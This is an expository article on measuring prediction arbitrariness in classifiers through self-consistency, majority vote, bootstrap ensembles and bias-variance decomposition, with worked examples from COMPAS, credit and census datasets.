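# Self-consistency and majority vote as tests of whether a model's prediction is reliable

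## Why can a prediction be unreliable when the model is accurate?

Self-consistency and majority vote test whether a machine-learning prediction is reliable by comparing it with the predictions of other models that the same training procedure could have produced. Both apply to classifiers, programs that assign each case one of a fixed set of labels, such as "will default" or "will not default" for a loan applicant. A developer builds a classifier by running a training procedure on a training set, a collection of past cases with their recorded labels. The developer then measures accuracy, the share of cases labeled correctly in a test set that was not used for training. Because accuracy is an average over all the test cases, it doesn't show whether a particular person's label would have been the same if the training set had been slightly different.

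Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this problem in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* using COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that researchers use to predict who will reoffend within two years. They trained 100 models by logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of a person's recorded features into a probability. The models differed only in the sample of records used to train them. All 100 models predicted that one person in the test set would reoffend, but they split evenly on another. If an agency deployed one of these models, the first person would get the same label from any of them, but the second person's label would depend entirely on which model the agency picked.

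Two models with similar accuracy can still disagree about individual cases. When there are two possible labels, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Suppose each errs on 33 cases in 100, which is about the error rate that Cooper and colleagues report for logistic regression on COMPAS. The models never disagree if they err on the same 33 people, but they disagree on 66 if their errors fall on entirely different people. The disagreement rate can therefore be anywhere from zero to twice the error rate. Two models that are each 99% accurate can differ on at most 2% of cases, but for someone in that 2%, the label still depends on which model is used.

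Cooper and colleagues found the two people in the demonstration by searching the test set for the most and the least consistent individuals, and do not present them as typical. Their instructions for reproducing the figure use ten models, not 100. An even split among ten models is fairly weak evidence of an even split among all possible models, because if 70% of them favoured one label, a sample of ten would still split five to five about one time in ten. A larger experiment in the same paper, with 101 random forests (each of which combines many decision trees), gives better evidence of how common such cases are. Nearly a quarter of COMPAS test cases came out close to an even split, and in about half of all cases at least 19 of the 101 models gave the minority label.

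### From one dataset to many models

This kind of comparison needs a population of models. Cooper and colleagues call the source of that population a learning process, meaning a training procedure run on varying training sets, which yields a distribution of possible models. (Other researchers also vary the random seed.) The deployed model is one draw from that distribution, and the question for any individual is how much their prediction depended on the draw.

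Researchers usually have one dataset and no way to collect a hundred more, so the usual substitute is the bootstrap, a resampling method from statistics. It makes a new training set, called a bootstrap replicate, by drawing examples at random from the original set, with replacement, until the replicate is as large as the original. From the records A, B, C, D and E, one replicate might be A, A, C, D, E and the next B, C, C, E, E. A replicate of a large dataset contains about 63% of the original records, some of them more than once. The researcher trains one model on each replicate and runs all the models on the same test cases. This only approximates collecting new data, because every replicate reuses the same original records, so if the original sample was unrepresentative, the replicates will tend to be unrepresentative in the same way.

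The trained models form an ensemble, and a label's vote share is the fraction of them that choose it. In the unanimous case one label has a vote share of 100%, and in the split case each label has 50%. A majority vote returns the label with the most votes, even if only 51 of 101 models chose it. Bagging, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains models on bootstrap replicates and predicts the label that most of them choose.

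Bagging often improves the accuracy of an unstable training procedure, but it doesn't help when the models split evenly on a case, because it must still return a label. The ensemble can instead abstain from predicting and leave the case to another decision process, such as a human reviewer.

### What makes the models differ

In the COMPAS experiment, Cooper and colleagues varied only the training data, to isolate its effect. Many training procedures add further randomness. A neural network typically starts from random parameter values and processes its training examples in random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. Two runs on identical data with different seeds therefore produce different models. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that such models can differ significantly in their predictions for a given test case.

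Removing one training example, the smallest possible change to the data, can reverse a model's predictions about other people. In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) tested such removals while holding the initial parameters and other sources of randomness fixed, because ordinary variation between training runs is otherwise hard to separate from the effect of the deletion. In one experiment, they trained small neural networks on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, as a stand-in for creditworthiness. One network predicted that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a bachelor's degree earned more than $50,000. Black and Fredrikson then removed the record of a 39-year-old man in the service industry who had left school after 11th grade, and the retrained network made the opposite prediction about the woman. The two people had no apparent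 connection. The same deletion reversed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset.

Their experiment on face matching, where a model decides whether two photographs show the same person, showed a larger effect. Between models whose training sets differed in one image, 12% of predictions changed, but accuracy moved by less than two percentage points. This means that between 5% and 7% of cases went from right to wrong, and the rest of the 12% went from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is only the difference between these two shares.

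Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, measured both kinds of change on seven datasets, most of them from finance or medicine. For each of the five tabular datasets, they trained 500 models per source of randomness, drew 24 at random, and counted the test cases on which any two of the 24 disagreed. For the two image datasets, they trained 200 models and compared fewer of them. The accuracy column below is for models trained with one example removed from the training data.

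| Dataset | Mean accuracy | Cases with any disagreement, one example removed | Cases with any disagreement, new random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 72.9% | 26.2% | 57.0% |
| Adult (income) | 84.3% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| Seizure | 97.6% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Warfarin dosing | 68.6% | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 82.0% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| Fashion MNIST (images) | 91.7% | 3.4% | 6.1% |
| Colorectal Histology (images) | 92.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |

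The standard deviation of accuracy in these runs was 0.3 percentage points or less on every dataset except German Credit, which has only 800 examples. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one model to another.

The disagreement figures count a case even if only one of the 24 models dissents, so a split of 23 to 1 counts the same as one of 12 to 12. The 57% for German Credit means that more than half of the applicants could have received a different label from at least one of the 24 models, not that two models typically disagree on more than half of the applicants. Judging how easily a given applicant's label could change requires a graded measure for each case.

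Developers' decisions are another source of variation. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, lists the choice of features, data processing, model architecture and training settings alongside the random seed. It distinguishes between choices made for a known effect, choices that merely follow convention, and arbitrary choices. The seed is the clearest example of an arbitrary choice, and it cannot justify a decision such as refusing someone a loan.

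### Three meanings of "reliable"

A "reliable" prediction may mean one that is probably correct, one that would stay the same if the model were retrained, or one for which the developer has trained enough models to be statistically confident which label most possible models would choose. In practice, a prediction can have one of these properties but lack another.

The Warfarin data show that a prediction can be stable but wrong. Models that recommend doses of this blood thinner are wrong on about 31% of test cases, but removing one training example produces any disagreement among them on only 3.3%. So on roughly 28% of the cases (31% minus 3.3%), all the compared models gave the same wrong answer, and retraining after such a deletion would not correct it.

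Black and Fredrikson give a reason to care about stability that does not depend on correctness. They argue that a loan decision is arbitrary if it depends on whether some unrelated person once applied to the same bank and ended up in the training data, and that one may call it unfair on that ground alone. A prediction that stays the same under such changes to the training data is not arbitrary in this sense, even when it is incorrect. An applicant with a stable but wrong label can still complain about the method or the data, but not that the decision depended on who else happened to apply.

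Statistical confidence about which label most models would choose does not mean that the models largely agree. Suppose 55% of the models a learning process could produce would approve a certain applicant. Twenty models would be too few to establish the majority. With ten thousand, it would be clear beyond reasonable doubt, but two models drawn at random would still disagree almost half the time. The selective ensembles of Black and colleagues provide this kind of confidence. They predict only when a statistical test shows which label most possible models would choose, and abstain otherwise. Black and colleagues point out that the majority label can itself be wrong, since a training procedure may consistently produce the same misclassification.

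Self-consistency is the probability that two models trained by the same learning process give a case the same label. It is 1 for the defendant on whom all the models agree and about one half for the defendant on whom they split. The calculation doesn't use the recorded label, so it cannot detect an error that all the models share. Self-consistency also depends on the learning process, so a prediction that stays the same across bootstrap replicates may still change with a new seed or a different architecture. Some researchers compare only models that perform well enough to deploy, known as the Rashomon set. In work on language models, "self-consistency" usually means a method that samples several answers from one model and returns the most common one.

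### Confidence scores and calibration

Most classifiers give each prediction a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of the positive label, and compare it with a cutoff, usually 0.5. Scores near the cutoff might identify unstable predictions without training a hundred models, because a small change in the model would push them across it.

A low confidence score sometimes identifies an unreliable prediction, but the score comes from one model and contains no direct information about other models. One network classed a 51-year-old woman as a high earner with a confidence of 0.87, yet removing one other person's record from the training data reversed the label. In a face-matching experiment, one pair of photographs went from a match with a score of 0.84 to a non-match with a score of 0.07. Models can also agree on a label when their confidence is low. If every model in an ensemble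 gave a case a score of 0.52, each would be close to undecided, but all would return the same label. Black and colleagues accept that abstaining on low-confidence cases may make predictions more consistent, but note that it does not guarantee consistency.

A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 70% turn out to have the label. Calibration compares scores with recorded outcomes across groups of cases, whereas self-consistency compares different models' predictions for a single case. Some outcomes are nearly unpredictable from the available features. Ganesh and colleagues observe that comparing more models adds little when the noise is in the outcomes themselves, and a calibrated probability near one half then describes the case accurately.

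Calibrated models can also disagree about the same person. Suppose one model gives a score of 0.7 to a group of 100 people that includes a certain defendant, and 70 of them reoffend. A retrained model places the same defendant in a different group of 100 with a score of 0.4, and 40 of them reoffend. Both scores would pass a calibration check because they match the outcomes in their groups, but with a cutoff of 0.5 the two models give the defendant opposite labels. Only a comparison between the models would reveal that the label depends on which one the agency uses.

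## What is the main prediction, and why do some researchers avoid it?

Researchers can measure how much models vary on one case by comparing the models' predictions with each other or with a single reference prediction. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One and Squared Loss* (Domingos, 2000) takes the second approach and calls the reference the main prediction. The main prediction is the one with the lowest average loss against the predictions of all the models a learning process could produce, treating each of those predictions in turn as the truth. Loss measures how bad it is to predict one value when the truth is another.

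The main prediction depends on the loss function. Under squared loss, which suits numerical predictions, it is the mean of the models' predictions. If two models predict 1 and two predict 2, the main prediction is 1.5, which none of them predicted. Classifiers usually use 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The main prediction is then the most common label, which is what a majority vote of all possible models would return. Since nobody can train all possible models, a majority vote of 101 of them estimates the main prediction.

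*Error-Correcting Output Coding Corrects Bias and Variance* (Kong and Dietterich, 1995) defined variance as the error left after subtracting bias. This variance could be negative, a flaw that Kohavi and Wolpert (1996) set out to avoid in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*. Domingos built on Kong and Dietterich's work but defined variance directly, as the average loss of the individual models' predictions relative to the main prediction. Under 0-1 loss, this is the share of models whose prediction differs from the most common label. If 60 of 101 models choose label 1 and 41 choose label 0, the variance is 41/101, or 40.6%. It can't be negative, and calculating it doesn't require the correct label.

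### Splitting error into noise, bias and variance

With a reference in place, Domingos could divide a learning process's expected error on a case into three parts. Noise is the loss that even the best possible prediction would incur, because people with identical records can have different outcomes. Bias is the loss of the main prediction relative to that best possible prediction, so under 0-1 loss it is 0 if the most common label is the best one and 1 if it isn't. Variance is the quantity just defined. A longer report on the same work, *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, gives the proofs. The formula is:

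expected error = c₁ × noise + bias + c₂ × variance

Under squared loss, both multipliers are 1, so the expected loss is the sum of its three parts. Under 0-1 loss with two labels, c₂ is +1 if the main prediction is the best label and −1 if it isn't, and c₁ is 2p − 1, where p is the share of models that choose the best label.

With no noise, if the correct label in the 60–41 vote is 1, bias is 0 and the expected error is 40.6%, all of it variance. If the correct label is 0, still with no noise, bias is 1 and the expected error is 100% minus 40.6%, or 59.4%. If label 1 is correct for only 90% of people with this record, noise is 10%, c₁ is about 0.19, and the expected error rises from the 40.6% in the first case to 42.5%.

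The minus sign is there because, with two labels, any model that disagrees with a wrong majority is right, so disagreement on such a case lowers the error. If a change to the training procedure made all 101 models agree on the wrong label, the error would rise from 59.4% to 100%. Domingos suggested that this helps explain why unstable methods such as decision trees classify so well. In experiments on 30 public datasets, with 100 bootstrap replicates each, the error that variance removed on cases with a wrong main prediction typically offset a large fraction of the error it added on the other cases.

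The formula is awkward to use because the multipliers depend on bias and variance. James (2003), in *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions*, showed that with two labels, c₁ equals (1 − 2 × bias)(1 − 2 × variance), so the parts multiply as well as add. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which reviews the same decomposition for use with current AI models, notes that researchers therefore can't average bias and variance separately over a dataset and then add the averages.

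Better definitions would not remove the problem, because Heskes (2025) proved in *Bias-variance decompositions* that 0-1 loss cannot have a "clean" decomposition. In a clean decomposition, noise depends only on the labels, variance depends only on the predictions, bias compares only the central values of the labels and predictions, and the three terms add up to the expected loss.

### When the vote is nearly even

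Cooper and colleagues compare the models in pairs instead of using the main prediction, partly because the main prediction can flip back and forth when the vote is close. Suppose 101 models split 51 to 50 and the researcher trains two more. If both predict the label that was behind, that label now leads 52 to 51. When the possible models are evenly divided, the chance of this is one in four. An exact tie has no main prediction unless researchers adopt a rule for breaking it.

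Adding more models usually solves this, but the number needed grows quickly as the split gets closer. If 55% of possible models favour one label, an ensemble of 101 will return the other label about one time in six, and an ensemble of 1,001 will do so less than one time in a thousand. If only 51% favour it, reaching that lower error rate would take roughly 24,000 models.

A simulation by James suggests how often an estimated main prediction is wrong. The task had 26 labels, and one of the methods, linear discriminant analysis, suited the way James had generated the data, so its true bias should have been about zero. With 100 training sets, however, the most common label differed from the best one on 1.6% of the input space, which James attributed to the small number of training sets. These mistakes added 0.0 percentage points to the error rate, because the two labels were almost equally likely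 to be correct there. For another family of methods, 100 training sets gave such inaccurate estimates of bias that James used 1,000.

A flip also affects some of Domingos's quantities much more than others. When a 51–50 vote becomes 51–52, the variance stays at 49.5%. If the label that lost its lead is correct, the expected error rises only from 49.5% to 50.5%, but the bias jumps from 0 to 1. The researcher would first attribute all the error to variance and then, after training two more models, report that the learning process is biased on this case. So the objection counts against giving a person the main prediction as their label and against reading much into the bias of a single close case, but not against using Domingos's variance to measure disagreement.

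### When the majority is certain but slim

With ten thousand models, a 55% majority is no longer in doubt, but Cooper and colleagues argue that a main prediction with such a slim margin can still be arbitrary. The main prediction doesn't show the margin, since it would be the same if all ten thousand models agreed. The selective ensembles of Black and colleagues guard against the main prediction flipping, but not against this kind of arbitrariness.

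Cooper and colleagues are right that a system hides how close the vote was if it returns only the main prediction. But Domingos's framework also includes the variance, the share of models that disagree with the main prediction, which is 45% for a 55–45 vote and zero for a unanimous one. Domingos also showed that bias, variance and the best label together determine the margin, which is the share of models that are right minus the share that are wrong. A researcher who reports the variance with the main prediction therefore discloses how slim the majority is.

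With two labels and 0-1 loss, comparing models in pairs adds no information beyond the share v of models that predict the less common label. Two models drawn at random disagree with probability 2v(1 − v), a conversion given in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026). For the 60–41 vote, v is 40.6% and the pairwise disagreement is 48.2%. Each number determines the other, so both rank every case in the same order.

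With three or more labels, pairwise disagreement can change while Domingos's variance stays the same, because the variance depends only on how many models differ from the main prediction, not on whether those models agree with one another. If half the models choose label A and the other half all choose B, the variance and the pairwise disagreement are both 50%. If the other half divide evenly between B and C, the variance is still 50%, but the pairwise disagreement rises to 62.5%.

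### When one error costs more than the other

The third difficulty arises when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose label 1 means "will reoffend", and an agency considers wrongly choosing 1 three times as bad as wrongly choosing 0. The models again split 60 to 41 in favour of 1. To find the main prediction, the researcher treats each model's prediction in turn as the truth and adds up the penalties for each candidate label.

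| Candidate label | Models that chose the other label | Cost of each mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| 1 | 41 | 3 | 123 |

The main prediction is 0, although most models chose 1. Cooper and colleagues worked out the general condition, which Domingos had not discussed. The minority label is the main prediction when

(cost of wrongly choosing the majority label) ÷ (cost of wrongly choosing the minority label) > (majority votes) ÷ (minority votes)

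Wrongly choosing label 1 is three times as bad as wrongly choosing the other label, but label 1 has only about 1.5 times as many votes. To be the better choice, it would need more than three quarters of the vote, or at least 76 of the 101 models. If the two ratios were equal, either label would do. The majority label is always the better choice when wrongly choosing it is no worse than wrongly choosing the other.

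This makes bias and variance hard to interpret. Suppose the person does reoffend and there is no noise, so 60 of the 101 models are right. The main prediction is wrong, so the case counts as biased even though most models are right. The variance is 60 × 3 ÷ 101, or 1.78. Domingos's formula still gives the correct expected cost, which is 41/101 or 0.41, but only because the multiplier on variance is now minus one third (1 − 1.78/3 = 0.41). Cooper and colleagues consider this version of the formula too carefully tailored to be useful in practice.

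The proof supports their view because it never uses the fact that the main prediction minimizes the average loss. With two labels, the equation would hold even if the researcher chose the reference label at random, because the multipliers adjust to whichever label is chosen. So the fact that the equation holds is not a reason to use the main prediction as the reference.

Domingos's definitions are also inconsistent, which matters only when errors carry unequal losses. He treats the models' predictions as the truth when finding the main prediction, but treats the main prediction as the truth when calculating the variance. Heskes proved that for asymmetric losses a clean decomposition is possible only if the reference is treated as the truth in both steps. In the example, this rule makes label 1 the reference, because treating it as the truth gives a total loss of 41, from the 41 models that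 would have wrongly chosen 0, compared with 180 for label 0. But the minority label can still be the reference under Heskes's rule, and would be if wrongly choosing 0 were the error with three times the loss.

A better reply is that the example may count the costs twice. Developers commonly use unequal costs to set the cutoff that turns each model's score into a label. With costs of 3 and 1, that cutoff is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, so each of the 60 models that chose label 1 had already given this person a score of at least 0.75. Weighting their votes by the same costs applies those costs a second time. A developer who has built the costs into the cutoffs can take a plain majority of the labels, which makes the most common label the reference again. The objection therefore holds against Domingos's general definition, but it doesn't rule out every central reference. James, who also measured variance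 around the most common label, avoided the issue by considering only symmetric losses, arguing that the meaning of bias and variance is otherwise unclear.

### What researchers lose without a reference

Cooper and colleagues accept that they give up Domingos's decomposition but say they don't need it. They want to know how much a person's label depends on the training sample, and they treat noise and bias as constant for a given learning process. Estimating either would require the best possible classifier, which is usually unknown. They add that earlier fairness researchers used Domingos's definition of variance without using the decomposition in their experiments.

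Their point about estimation is fair. Domingos assumed no noise in his own experiments. James warns that this assumption can drastically overstate bias, because any unpredictability in the outcomes then counts as the classifier's error. James instead estimated noise from the labels of the three nearest cases, which assumes that similar cases have similar chances of each outcome.

People who want to improve a classifier have more reason to keep the decomposition. James advises a more flexible method if bias causes most of the error, and a less flexible one if variance does. *Ensembles of Random Sphere Cover Classifiers* (2014) describes the main benefit of using the decomposition on ensembles as finding out whether an improvement came from less bias, less variance on cases where the main prediction is right, or more variance on cases where it is wrong.

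The distinction also determines whether a majority vote will help. Nikolaou proved that voting among independently trained copies of a two-label classifier rapidly removes variance as the number of copies grows, but leaves the main prediction unchanged. If the shares in the 60–41 example hold for all possible models and there is no noise, a large enough vote would cut the error from 40.6% to almost zero when label 1 is correct, but raise it from 59.4% to almost 100% when label 0 is correct. The pairwise disagreement is 48.2% either way, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

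Domingos's variance is 40.6% in both, so it can't distinguish them either. Separating them requires bias, which depends on the correct label. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, proved that this dependence is unavoidable under 0-1 loss, since the difference between the average model's error and the ensemble's error depends on the true label for any rule that combines the models' predictions. They kept the majority vote as their reference and measured the effect of disagreement on error separately from the disagreement itself.

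James had earlier drawn the same distinction for variance, using an example with three labels. Two classifiers each choose the same wrong label half the time, so both have a variance of 50%. The rest of the time, the first mostly chooses the best label, and its variance lowers the error by one percentage point. The second mostly chooses the least likely label, and its variance raises the error by 11 points.

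## How is self-consistency defined and calculated?

Cooper and colleagues define self-consistency as the probability that two models from the same learning process agree on a case, without comparing either model to a central reference. Suppose 70% of the possible models would label a loan applicant "will default". Two models would both choose that label with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both choose the other with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The applicant's self-consistency is the sum, 0.58.

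The name "self-consistency" comes from logic and legal theory, where two judgments on the same matter shouldn't contradict each other. It can mislead because self-consistency here is a property of a learning process and a case together, not of a single deployed model. If a developer doubles the size of the training set, the learning process changes, and every applicant's self-consistency value may change too.

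### Counting pairs

Researchers estimate this probability as the fraction of model pairs in an ensemble that agree. Suppose three of five models predict label 1 and two predict label 0. Five models form ten pairs. Each of the three disagrees with each of the two, so six pairs disagree and four agree. The estimated self-consistency is 4/10, or 0.4.

The same count works for any ensemble. Let B₀ be the number of models that predict 0, B₁ the number that predict 1, and B their sum. The ensemble contains B(B − 1)/2 pairs, of which B₀ × B₁ disagree. Dividing the second number by the first gives the pairwise disagreement, and subtracting that from 1 gives the estimate:

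SC = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ ÷ (B(B − 1))

An ensemble of 101 models has 5,050 pairs.

| Vote | Disagreeing pairs | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 101–0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 100–1 | 100 | 0.980 |
| 87–14 | 1,218 | 0.759 |
| 86–15 | 1,290 | 0.745 |
| 60–41 | 2,460 | 0.513 |
| 51–50 | 2,550 | 0.495 |

With two labels, the true probability that two models agree can't be lower than 0.5, yet the estimate for a 51–50 vote is 0.495 because it excludes pairs of a model with itself. Each of the 51 models agrees with 50 others and disagrees with 50, while each of the 50 agrees with 49 others and disagrees with 51, so slightly fewer than half of all pairs agree. The shortfall is larger in small ensembles. A 5–5 vote gives 0.444, and two models that disagree give 0.

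Also pairing each model with itself would keep the estimate at 0.5 or above, but make it too high on average, because a model always agrees with itself. If all possible models were evenly divided on a case, ten of them would give an average estimate of 0.55 by this method and exactly 0.5 by the correct count. Kohavi and Wolpert had already warned, in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, that using the observed frequencies directly gives biased estimates of the terms in their decomposition, and showed how to correct them. The same issue explains why, in the 60–41 example, the formula 2v(1 − v) gives a disagreement of 48.2%, whereas counting pairs among 101 sampled models gives 48.7%. The formula's figure is right if 60–41 is the split among all possible models.

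Self-consistency changes quickly near unanimity and hardly at all near a tie. One dissenting vote lowers it from 1 to 0.980, but going from 52–49 to 51–50 lowers it by only 0.0004. For a large ensemble, it equals (1 + m²)/2, where m is the difference between the two vote shares. Because m is squared, a small difference has almost no effect. Every vote from 51–50 to 59–42 gives a value between 0.495 and 0.510. This is reasonable for a measure of how much the choice of model matters, since two models disagree about half the time throughout that range. But a value close to 0.5 can come from a vote with a lead of 17.

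### Error costs and true labels

Cooper and colleagues derived self-consistency from a broader definition of variance, the average loss between two models' predictions when one of them serves as the truth. If wrongly predicting 1 costs C₀₁ and wrongly predicting 0 costs C₁₀, each disagreeing pair incurs one cost in one order and the other cost in the reverse order. The variance is therefore

(C₀₁ + C₁₀) × B₀ × B₁ ÷ (B(B − 1))

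When both costs are 1, this variance is the pairwise disagreement. Otherwise, its size depends on the units of cost. Costs of 1 and 3 give twice the variance of costs of 0.5 and 1.5, although both pairs have the same ratio and lead to identical decisions. Cooper and colleagues set both costs to 1 because they wanted to measure only how much the models disagree.

The costs still affect the votes, because developers use them to set the cutoff for each model's score. If missing a defaulter is three times as bad as wrongly predicting a default, the cutoff, C₀₁/(C₀₁ + C₁₀), is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. Suppose five models score two loan applicants as follows.

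| Applicant | Scores for "will default" | SC with cutoff 0.5 | SC with cutoff 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.42, 0.46, 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Second | 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.29, 0.31 | 1 | 0.4 |

Both columns use the same models and scores, but lowering the cutoff makes the first applicant's label stable and the second's unstable. A developer who changes the cutoff must therefore recalculate everyone's self-consistency, but doesn't need to retrain the models if the scores are still available.

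Calculating self-consistency doesn't require the true label, so a bank can calculate it for an applicant when deciding whether to lend, before anyone knows whether the applicant will repay. James had required this kind of independence of any reasonable definition of variance. The definition must describe how the predictions vary and must not depend on how the outcomes are distributed. A method with low variance therefore still has low variance whatever the outcomes in the test data are.

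Cooper and colleagues see a further advantage for fairness research, where the recorded labels may reflect past discrimination. The advantage is limited because the models learned from the same kind of labels. If past loan officers recorded one group's applications unfairly, all 101 models may agree on predictions that reproduce this unfairness.

### More than two labels

Cooper and colleagues studied only two-label tasks, but their definition works for any number of labels. Two models agree if both choose the first label, or both choose the second, and so on. If p₁, p₂, … are the shares of all possible models that choose each label, then

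SC = p₁² + p₂² + …

Nikolaou gives the equivalent formula for disagreement, one minus this sum. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, self-consistency is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.46. For a finite ensemble, the researcher again leaves out each model's pairing with itself. If B₁, B₂, … are now the votes for each label, the estimate is

SC = (B₁(B₁ − 1) + B₂(B₂ − 1) + …) ÷ (B(B − 1))

With two labels, this reduces to the earlier formula.

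The lowest possible value falls as the number of labels rises. It is 1/3 when the models' predictions are split evenly among three labels and 1/10 with ten. A value of 0.5 is the minimum in a two-label task but well above the minimum in a ten-label task, so there is reason to normalise for the number of labels before comparing tasks.

Self-consistency and the leading label's share can also rank cases differently. Two labels with 50% each give a self-consistency of 0.5, but one label with 55% and three others with 15% each give only 0.37, even though the leading share is larger. Nikolaou's bounds limit how far the two measures can differ. Pairwise disagreement is at least the share of models outside the leading label and at most twice that share. If 90% of models choose the same label, two models disagree between 10% and 20% of the time.

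### Older forms of the measure

The quantity itself is much older than its use for detecting arbitrary decisions. Sapir (2018), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Survival Analysis Problems*, writes out the variance that Kohavi and Wolpert proposed in 1996:

variance = ½ × (1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …))

The sum in brackets is self-consistency, which therefore equals one minus twice this variance. For the applicant whom 70% of models label as a defaulter, the variance is 0.21 and self-consistency is 1 − 0.42, or 0.58. Unlike Domingos's variance, Kohavi and Wolpert's does not use a main prediction, so researchers could measure disagreement without one decades before the term "self-consistency" was used for this.

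Kohavi and Wolpert's variance was mainly a tool for comparing algorithms. Sapir used it to compare two methods of predicting patients' survival, an ordinary regression and a version that penalizes complexity. For each training-set size, Sapir trained both methods on 20 random subsets, measured the variance on a common test set, and averaged the results over ten test sets. The penalized method had lower variance for liver patients but higher variance for lymphoma patients. Because the results were averaged into one number per method and training-set size, they didn't show which patients' predictions were unstable.

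The pair-counting estimate is older still. In 1971 the statistician Joseph Fleiss published a measure of agreement among human raters, now called Fleiss's kappa. Suppose 14 psychiatrists each give a patient one of five diagnoses, and the votes are 0, 2, 6, 4 and 2. Fleiss's first step is to find the fraction of pairs of psychiatrists who agree about this patient:

(2 × 1 + 6 × 5 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ (14 × 13) = 46/182 = 0.253

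Replace the psychiatrists with models and this is the estimate of self-consistency, down to the omission of self-pairs.

Fleiss then averaged the results over all patients and corrected for chance by comparing this average with the agreement expected if raters chose diagnoses at random, at the frequencies seen in the whole dataset. Self-consistency has no such correction, which matters when one label is very common. If 95% of all predictions are "will repay", models that assigned labels at random at that rate would agree 90.5% of the time. An average self-consistency of 0.95 would then correspond to a kappa of only 0.47. For one applicant, the uncorrected figure is more useful because it indicates how likely another model would be to decide differently. When datasets have different label frequencies, however, comparing their average self-consistency can overstate how well a learning process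 distinguishes between cases.

A third precursor dealt directly with machine learning. In *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, a manuscript dated August 1994, Turney defined the stability of a learning algorithm as the expected agreement between two models trained on separate samples from the same source. He was motivated by engineers who were using decision trees to find the causes of low yield in a factory. They lost confidence when new batches of data produced radically different trees, even if the trees were accurate.

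Turney estimated stability by splitting the data in half, training a model on each half, comparing the two, and repeating the procedure. Each comparison requires two new models, whereas comparing every pair among 101 bootstrap models gives 5,050 comparisons, though these carry less information than 5,050 separate ones because they share models. Turney also averaged over inputs instead of scoring each case, and preferred artificial inputs in which every combination of features was equally likely. Two trees that rely on different but closely correlated features may agree on nearly all real cases, and artificial inputs reveal the difference. This is useful to an engineer who wants to understand a process, but a bank needs to know how stable the predictions are for its actual applicants.

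Researchers who build ensembles have used related measures, but they usually want the classifiers to be diverse, because a vote can correct errors that the members don't share. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared ten statistics for this diversity, including pairwise disagreement, Kohavi and Wolpert's variance and a measure of agreement between raters. The statistics are based on whether each classifier is right or wrong, so calculating them requires true labels. When there are only two possible labels, however, the count of disagreeing pairs is the same whether one compares the classifiers' predictions or their correctness, since exactly one of two disagreeing classifiers is right.

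Cooper and colleagues put the per-case value to new uses. They treated a low value as evidence that a decision about a particular person is arbitrary, used the value to decide when to abstain, and compared its distribution across demographic groups. Black and colleagues' selective ensembles, from about the same time, use a different criterion for abstaining.

### Comparing groups of people

A mean self-consistency of 0.75 could come from a test set in which everyone scores 0.75, or from one in which half the people score 1 and the other half 0.5. Because the average hides this difference, Cooper and colleagues plot the cumulative distribution. The horizontal axis shows self-consistency, and the height of the curve at each point is the share of test cases at or below that level. If every prediction were perfectly stable, the curve would stay at zero and jump to 100% at a self-consistency of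 1. The earlier the curve rises, the more predictions are unstable. They repeat the calculation on ten different splits of the data into training and test sets, which shows how much the curve varies.

Drawing a separate curve for each demographic group shows whether unstable predictions are more common in one group, a pattern Cooper and colleagues call systematic arbitrariness. They summarize the difference between the curves with the Wasserstein-1 distance. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015) describes this family of distances in terms of how much mass has to move, and how far, to make one distribution match the other.

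Suppose everyone in group A has a self-consistency of 1. In group B, 80% of people have a self-consistency of 1 and the other 20% have 0.604, the value for a 74–27 vote. For B to match A, the scores of that 20% must rise by 0.396, so the distance between the groups is 0.2 × 0.396, or about 0.079. This equals the area between the two groups' cumulative curves, which is how Cooper and colleagues express the distance.

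The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a common alternative, measures only the largest vertical gap between the curves. In the example, that gap is 20 percentage points, and it would stay the same if the less stable fifth of B had 100–1 votes instead of 74–27. The Wasserstein distance would drop from 0.079 to 0.004, which better reflects that those votes would be nearly unanimous. The Wasserstein distance can also detect differences between groups with the same average. If everyone in one group scores 0.75, while half of the other group scores 0.5 and half scores 1, both means are 0.75 but the distance is 0.25.

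Cooper and colleagues' formula for calculating the distance from data doesn't quite match their definition. It takes a plain average of the gaps between the curves at the 51 self-consistency values that an ensemble of 101 models can produce. Those values are closer together near 0.5, with 26 of them below 0.63, so the average gives extra weight to differences among the least stable cases. For groups A and B, the gap is 20 points at 27 of the 51 values, so the formula gives 0.106, while the definition gives 0.079.

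The 51 values correspond to 0 to 50 votes for the less common label, so multiplying the distance by 51 gives the average number of those votes per person that would have to change to make the groups match. For A and B, this is 5.4 votes. Cooper and colleagues report a distance of 0.127 between men and women in Old Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, and 0.007 between racial groups in COMPAS. If they used the formula as printed, these distances correspond to about 6.5 votes and about a third of a vote.

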